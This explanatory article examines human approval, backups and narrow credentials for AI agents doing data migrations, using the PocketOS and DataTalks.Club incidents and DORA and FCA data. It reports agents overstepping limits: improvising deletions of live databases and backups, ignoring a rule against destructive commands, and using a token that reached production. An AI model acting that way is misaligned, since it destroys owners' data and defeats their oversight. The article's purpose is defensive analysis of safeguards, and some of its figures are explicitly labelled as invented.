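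In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude treated as normal. The other two scripts overwrote settings, and Claude took one for a routine installation and the other for a routine repair. All three changes were still pending the user's decision, so the study counts them as correctable. But no real users took part, and a person might well accept the changes for the same reasons.

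This is a serious limit for migrations, which often consist entirely of copying something and deleting the original. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. It would be harder to spot in a real migration, which might change 10,000 files and delete one that matters.

The 112 routine tasks tested whether the extra protection interfered with simple work. Each was a single operation, such as moving or searching a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and its average number of stops for user permission fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. OpenAI's Codex without YoloFS completed all of them and also averaged 0.4 stops. The stop counts exclude the time a user would spend on the final review.

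Staged changes aren't a backup, because they are on the same disk as the originals and a disk failure could destroy both. YoloFS also controls only files, so it couldn't have held back the agent's request to another company's server, which deleted PocketOS's volume. It might have helped one step earlier if the token the agent needed for that request was in a file outside the project, because YoloFS can ask the user before an agent reads such a file.

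### What no backup can undo

A restore brings back data, but it doesn't reverse what has already happened outside the system, and leaked secrets are the clearest example. Leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17% of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues assessed harm. The owner can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but can't do the same for a customer's home address or medical history.

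Sent messages are also permanent. If the theatre's new server sends 300 customers a mistaken notice that their performance is cancelled, the theatre can only send a correction, and some people will already have made other plans.

Restoring a company's database doesn't change the records other companies hold. When PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old copy, some newer customers no longer had accounts in it, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. The later recovery presumably made this much easier, although PocketOS would still have had to combine the recovered data with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

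Even if all the data is recovered, its absence can cause harm in the meantime. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Google describes an email provider that told its users their messages were gone for good, then found them several days later. By then, many users had set up accounts elsewhere.

Rolling back a migration is hardest when new data has been written after cutover, because the rollback itself can lose that data. Suppose the theatre switches to the new server at 6:00 on Monday, with 48,210 bookings, and finds a serious fault at noon on Tuesday, after selling 150 more. Returning to the old server would remove those 150 bookings from the live site. The old database would also give the next customer booking number 48,211, which is already on someone else's ticket.

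To avoid this, the theatre can first stop sales on the new server, then export the 150 bookings, check that the fault hasn't damaged them and load them into the old database. It should set the next booking number to 48,361 before reopening the old site. This is manageable for 150 bookings. After a month there would be several thousand, along with refunds and changed seats, and repairing the new system would probably be easier than going back.

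Another option is to keep copying new bookings from the new server to the old one after cutover. The theatre could then go back at any time and lose very little data. But the old database would then act as a replica, so any bad bookings the new server wrote would be copied to it too. The theatre would still need a separate backup of the old database from just before cutover.

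## The case for and against keeping a person in the decision

Backups can recover most of what an agent destroys, but they can't recall a mistaken email or make a leaked address private again. That is a reason to have a person approve a migration before it starts, even though reviewers take time and miss many mistakes. The argument for launch approval has five premises:

1. Agents make mistakes in migrations.
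2. Some of those mistakes can't be undone.
3. A person knows things the agent doesn't, such as what matters to the business, which systems are live and what the company has promised its customers.
4. A review costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent.
5. Somebody has to answer for the decision to launch.

### How well the premises hold

Agents make mistakes, and nobody has measured how often in real migrations. The rate is probably falling as models improve, but it would have to fall a long way before a large company could ignore it. Even at one ruined database per 1,000 migrations, a company that moves 2,000 databases should expect to ruin two.

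Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the step. Mistakes in code usually can be. Anthropic (2026), in a guide based on its own large code migrations, describes the worst case as deleting the branch (the separate copy of the code where the work happens) and trying again. But deleting an old server or emailing customers can't be undone. The risk of permanent mistakes is therefore a much stronger reason to require human approval for certain steps than for everything an agent does.

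The premise about knowledge is strongest for things nobody wrote down. Suppose the theatre's manager promised some regular customers by phone that they could keep their seats next season, and noted this in a column that no program reads. An agent might reasonably drop the column as unused, but the manager would know why it has to stay. On technical facts, the agent may know more than the reviewer. It can look up which database is receiving traffic, for example. Crane didn't know that PocketOS's domain token could delete a production volume, so he would have been poorly placed to review what the token could do.

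The choice of approver therefore matters a good deal. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations build and release software, warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. The theatre may need two people to review the plan, with the manager checking the promises and an engineer checking the servers.

Accountability is partly a legal matter. Rules such as the payment card industry's security standard often require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. An engineer who has an agent write a plan and then approves it alone arguably defeats the rule's purpose, because one person still controls the whole process.

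Diego Quiroga, an engineering leader at Microsoft quoted by LeadDev, says "The accountability needs to stay with humans." But a company can be accountable for a decision that no employee individually approved, as a bank is for the payments its computers make overnight. A signature also means little if the signer had no realistic chance of seeing the fault. This premise shows that somebody must be responsible for the migration, but the other premises are needed to show that the person should also review the plan.

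### What the safeguards prevent together

No real figures exist for the premise about cost, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a company runs 100 migrations and 10 of the plans have a flaw that would destroy data. Reviewers catch 60% of the flawed plans by reading the previews. The trial catches half of the rest, and backups recover the data in 90% of the cases that both miss.

| Stage | Flawed plans stopped or repaired | Still a problem |
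|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 10 |
| Preview and human review | 6 | 4 |
| Trial in a VM | 2 | 2 |
| Backups | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The company would permanently lose data about once in 500 migrations, although no single safeguard is more than 90% effective. Removing one safeguard at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Safeguards in use | Flawed plans that reach the real target | Permanent losses |
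|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 | 0.2 |
| No human review | 5 | 0.5 |
| No trial | 4 | 0.4 |
| No backups | 2 | 2 |

On these figures, backups do the most to prevent permanent loss, while human review does the most to stop flawed plans from running on live systems. Without a reviewer, three more migrations in every 100 would damage a live system, and even a successful restore can mean hours of downtime.

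Suppose that a review takes two hours and costs $120, a permanent loss costs $50,000, and an outage that ends in a successful restore costs $2,000. Review prevents 0.3 permanent losses and 2.7 such outages per 100 migrations, which saves $204 per migration, only $84 more than the review costs. Without backups, the same review would prevent three permanent losses per 100 migrations and save $1,500 per migration. For a code migration where a flaw wastes only $500 of work, review would save $15, so the company would do better to skip it.

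Review probably costs more than the reviewer's wages, because other teams have to wait if one careful engineer must approve every migration. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend checking AI output a "verification tax" and predicts that testing and change approval will need to expand as agents produce more. Mistakes also cost money. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA's sample calculation includes a $344,000 loss from downtime because it assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. The loss depends on that assumption, so the calculation is useful mainly as a template for a company's own estimate.

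### When one mistake defeats several safeguards

The figure of 0.2 depends on each safeguard working as well on plans that earlier safeguards missed as on any others. A wrong state file can break that assumption. Terraform computes the preview from the state file, so the reviewer reads a false list of changes. If the team builds its trial environment from the same files, the trial will probably pass. If deleting the database also deletes its snapshots, the same command removes the backups.

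Suppose that two of the 10 flawed plans have a cause like this, which defeats all the safeguards at once, and that the other eight behave as before. The two plans cause two permanent losses. The other eight cause 0.16 (8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1). The total is 2.16, nearly eleven times the original figure. In general, if *c* of the 10 plans have a shared cause of failure, the expected number of losses is:

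losses = *c* + 0.02 × (10 − *c*)

With only one such plan, the total is 1.18, still about six times 0.2. Better reviewers would hardly help here. If they caught 90% of the ordinary flaws instead of 60%, the total with two such plans would fall only from 2.16 to 2.04.

Separating the backups helps far more. If the wrong state file still makes the review and the trial ineffective but can't affect the backups, those two plans together cause 0.2 losses and the total is 0.36. This is the main reason to keep backups outside Terraform, as Grigorev now does. He explains in alexeyondata that he also addressed the cause by moving the state file from his laptop to Amazon's storage service, so he can't leave it behind when he changes computers. Before the deletion, he had assumed the file was already there.

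The review and the trial can also fail for the same non-technical reason. If both rely on the agent's inventory, both will miss anything left out of it, such as the theatre's reminder job.

### Which safeguards would have stopped the two losses

At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, an agent deleted a live database and the backups its owner could see. The table gives estimates of what each safeguard would have done. These are judgements, because the events can't be rerun. The last two rows are measures that don't depend on a reviewer.

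| Safeguard | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole job at the start | No. The deletion wasn't part of the original plan. | No. The job was a routine one in staging. |
| Preview of the deletion | Probably, if Grigorev had checked the identifiers. | Perhaps, if it had shown that the volume held production data. |
| Separate approval of the deletion | Only with a preview. He saw the command and found the agent's reason convincing. | Probably. Nobody had asked for a deletion. |
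| Trial in a VM | No. The agent swapped the state file later, during the cleanup. | No. The agent was already in a test environment, with a token that reached production. |
| Recent backups kept elsewhere | They wouldn't have stopped the deletion, but he could have restored the data himself. | The same. The newest separate copy was three months old. |
| Narrow credentials | Yes, if they couldn't delete the course platform. | Yes, if the token could only manage domains. |
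| Deletion protection or a delay | Probably, unless the agent had switched it off. | Yes, if someone had noticed in time. |

In both cases the agent improvised the deletion while trying to fix another problem. Even a careful review of the migration plan beforehand would have missed the deletion, and only a check at the moment it happened could have caught it. Crane wants such a check for destructive operations, with a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. The text message is the better idea, since an agent can type a name.

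According to Crane, PocketOS's written rules told the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent quoted one of those rules back to him afterwards. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits, and the evidence from Terraform and Prisma supports him.

Two famous losses can't show how much human approval helps in general, because it doesn't make the news when an engineer reads a preview, sees "1 to destroy" and cancels the run. The incidents are better evidence of which arrangements fail than of how often the others succeed.

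### Rubber stamps and change advisory boards

A reviewer who approves everything adds delay and little else. In the invented example, if reviewers caught 10% of the flawed plans instead of 60%, permanent losses would be 0.45 per 100 migrations, compared with 0.5 with no reviewer. A careless review can be worse than none, because other people may rely on it. If the team also skipped the trial because "somebody has approved it", losses would rise to 0.9 per 100 migrations.

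Experiments have found that reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes. Large companies showed signs of weak review well before they had agents. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Many firms sent major changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who approve changes other people have prepared. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards didn't reject any all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

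The boards may still have been useful despite those numbers. Teams may fix a weak proposal before it reaches the board, and firms told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to split up. Firms shorten some of the usual checks for emergency changes, yet only about 1.5% of these caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that people may take more care in an emergency, or may not record a new incident when one is already open.

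The best-known evidence against approval comes from research on DevOps, in which the same teams build and run software. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, examined approval by an external body such as a manager or a change advisory board. Teams that needed such approval released software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, and the share of their changes that went wrong in production was no better. The book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* traces the analysis to surveys from 2014 to 2017.

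A later survey report with the same main title, DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), tested the question again. Respondents whose organisations had a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that the process was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the explanation that extra approvals might do harm by slowing teams down, which leads them to release changes in larger batches that fail more often.

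This is a serious objection to sending migrations to an outside board, but a much weaker one to launch approval itself. DORA recommends that another member of the same team approve every change, with automated tests to catch what that person misses. Its current guidance still cites the 2019 result. DORA also advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, and warns that treating every change alike leaves people without enough attention for the ones that need it.

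The surveys are also limited as evidence about migrations. They show correlations, and failures may partly explain the approvals, since DORA itself points out that organisations often add approvals after a series of failures. Most of the changes were presumably ordinary software releases, which a team can reverse within minutes. An approval process that does nothing for the average release could still be worth having for the rare change that would delete a database.

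The FCA's data supports parts of both positions. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, which agrees with DORA. But firms also did better if they had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, or if they drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to assess risks. This partly supports the premise that people contribute knowledge, although well-run firms may simply do everything better.

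*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) summarises a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, in which greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. Harvey and DeBellis argue that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests, good version control and quick feedback. The survey doesn't show whether human approval would have prevented the extra failures, but it suggests that a team whose only control is a human reviewer will struggle as its agents speed up.

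### Automated review and Anthropic's code migrations

Programs and other agents can check far more work than people can, and they don't get bored. Much of the software industry has already accepted this for code. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites GitHub figures showing that its Copilot agent has done more than 60 million reviews, ten times as many as about a year earlier, and that over a fifth of all reviews on the site involve an agent. Amplifying looked at a small sample of 268 accepted code changes written by agents in July and August 2026 and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. The sample covered public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars.

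Human review is also now a bottleneck. O'Reilly reports that in a June 2026 talk, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slows her team any more, but verification, code review and security do.

Anthropic's own code migrations are a strong example of automated checking. Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks, more than anyone could have read closely in that time. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

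Sumner put his effort into the process instead. He worked out a rulebook for the translation with Claude, then tested it. One agent translated three files by the rules, a second translated three as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third turned the differences into better rules. The test exposed two critical problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files. During the main run, two reviewing agents looked for faults in each piece of work, and a third settled their disagreements. When the same mistake kept appearing, the fix went into the rulebook and the agents redid the affected files.

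The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old code. Nineteen regressions appeared afterwards, and the team has fixed them all. That is roughly one per 50,000 lines, which is very few for a project of this size. There may be other regressions not yet found, and Anthropic benefits from a favorable account because it sells the agent.

The 19 regressions are a warning for migrations of live data, though. Each one passed every test and several rounds of automated review. Correcting the code fixed them, but it wouldn't restore a column that a similar fault had dropped from a customer database.

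Automated review also needs something to compare the result with. When Mike Krieger moved another Anthropic program from Python to TypeScript over a weekend, he had no ready-made tests that suited both versions, so he ran seven realistic scenarios through each and treated every difference as a fault. A theatre copying its bookings to a new server can likewise have a program compare every record. But if the theatre wants to merge two columns or discard old accounts, the new database should differ from the old one, and somebody has to decide which differences are right.

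Anthropic's guide advises teams to test the checker by running it on the original code, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail. A migration team could delete one booking from a trial copy and see whether the comparison detects the loss. This takes very little work and would expose a check that always passes. The guide also recommends spending the most human time at the start, on the rules and the small test run. It advises teams to "review loop results, not code", so people still make decisions in these projects, but about the process rather than about each change.

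Some owners go further and let an agent work unsupervised. Michael Chinen has written about a server migration that an agent completed successfully this way. There will be many more such successes, and they are evidence that current agents can do the job. They are weak evidence that approval is unnecessary, because with the invented figures above, 90 of the 100 migrations would go well without any safeguards. A team would need about 300 successful migrations in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 fails. Someone who has a backup and would lose only their own files can reasonably take the risk without waiting for that evidence.

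### Taking away the power to destroy

Making a destructive action impossible is often better than asking a person to confirm it, because a yes-or-no question relies on somebody reading it. When a database no longer matched its migration history, Prisma used to offer to reset it. The prompt warned that all data would be lost, but typing a single "y" was enough to proceed. Prisma stopped offering the reset in version 6.5.

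Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion shows why a design change can be less disruptive than a confirmation prompt. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on Railway's interface to carry out any authenticated request immediately. A confirmation step could have broken those scripts. Railway chose a 48-hour delay, which keeps them working and gives the owner time to reverse a mistake, whoever made it.

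Narrower credentials work in a similar way. On its engineering blog, Mika describes letting an agent build cloud infrastructure on its own with an account that could watch a test environment and do three specific things. The credentials folder contained nothing else, so the agent had no access to production. When the system refused an action, the controlling program set the task aside, recorded the exact command and referred it to a person. This happened dozens of times, and the work continued.

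If a migration doesn't need an action, blocking that action is better than asking a person to approve it. For example, withholding the password needed to delete backups protects them better than requiring a person's approval.

But a migration eventually has to change the real target by moving the live address, stopping the old database and later deleting the old server, and whoever or whatever makes those changes needs the power to do so. If the agent holds that power permanently, the original risk returns. If a deployment system holds it, the system needs a rule for when to act, and one such rule is to require a person's approval of the particular plan.

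Narrow credentials also make that approval more useful. The theatre could let its agent read the old server and write to the new one, but give only the manager the credential for deletions. The agent could then do nearly all the work without interruption, and the manager would see a request only when the agent reached a step it couldn't perform. As at Mika, the request would include the exact command. It should also include a preview of what the command would delete.
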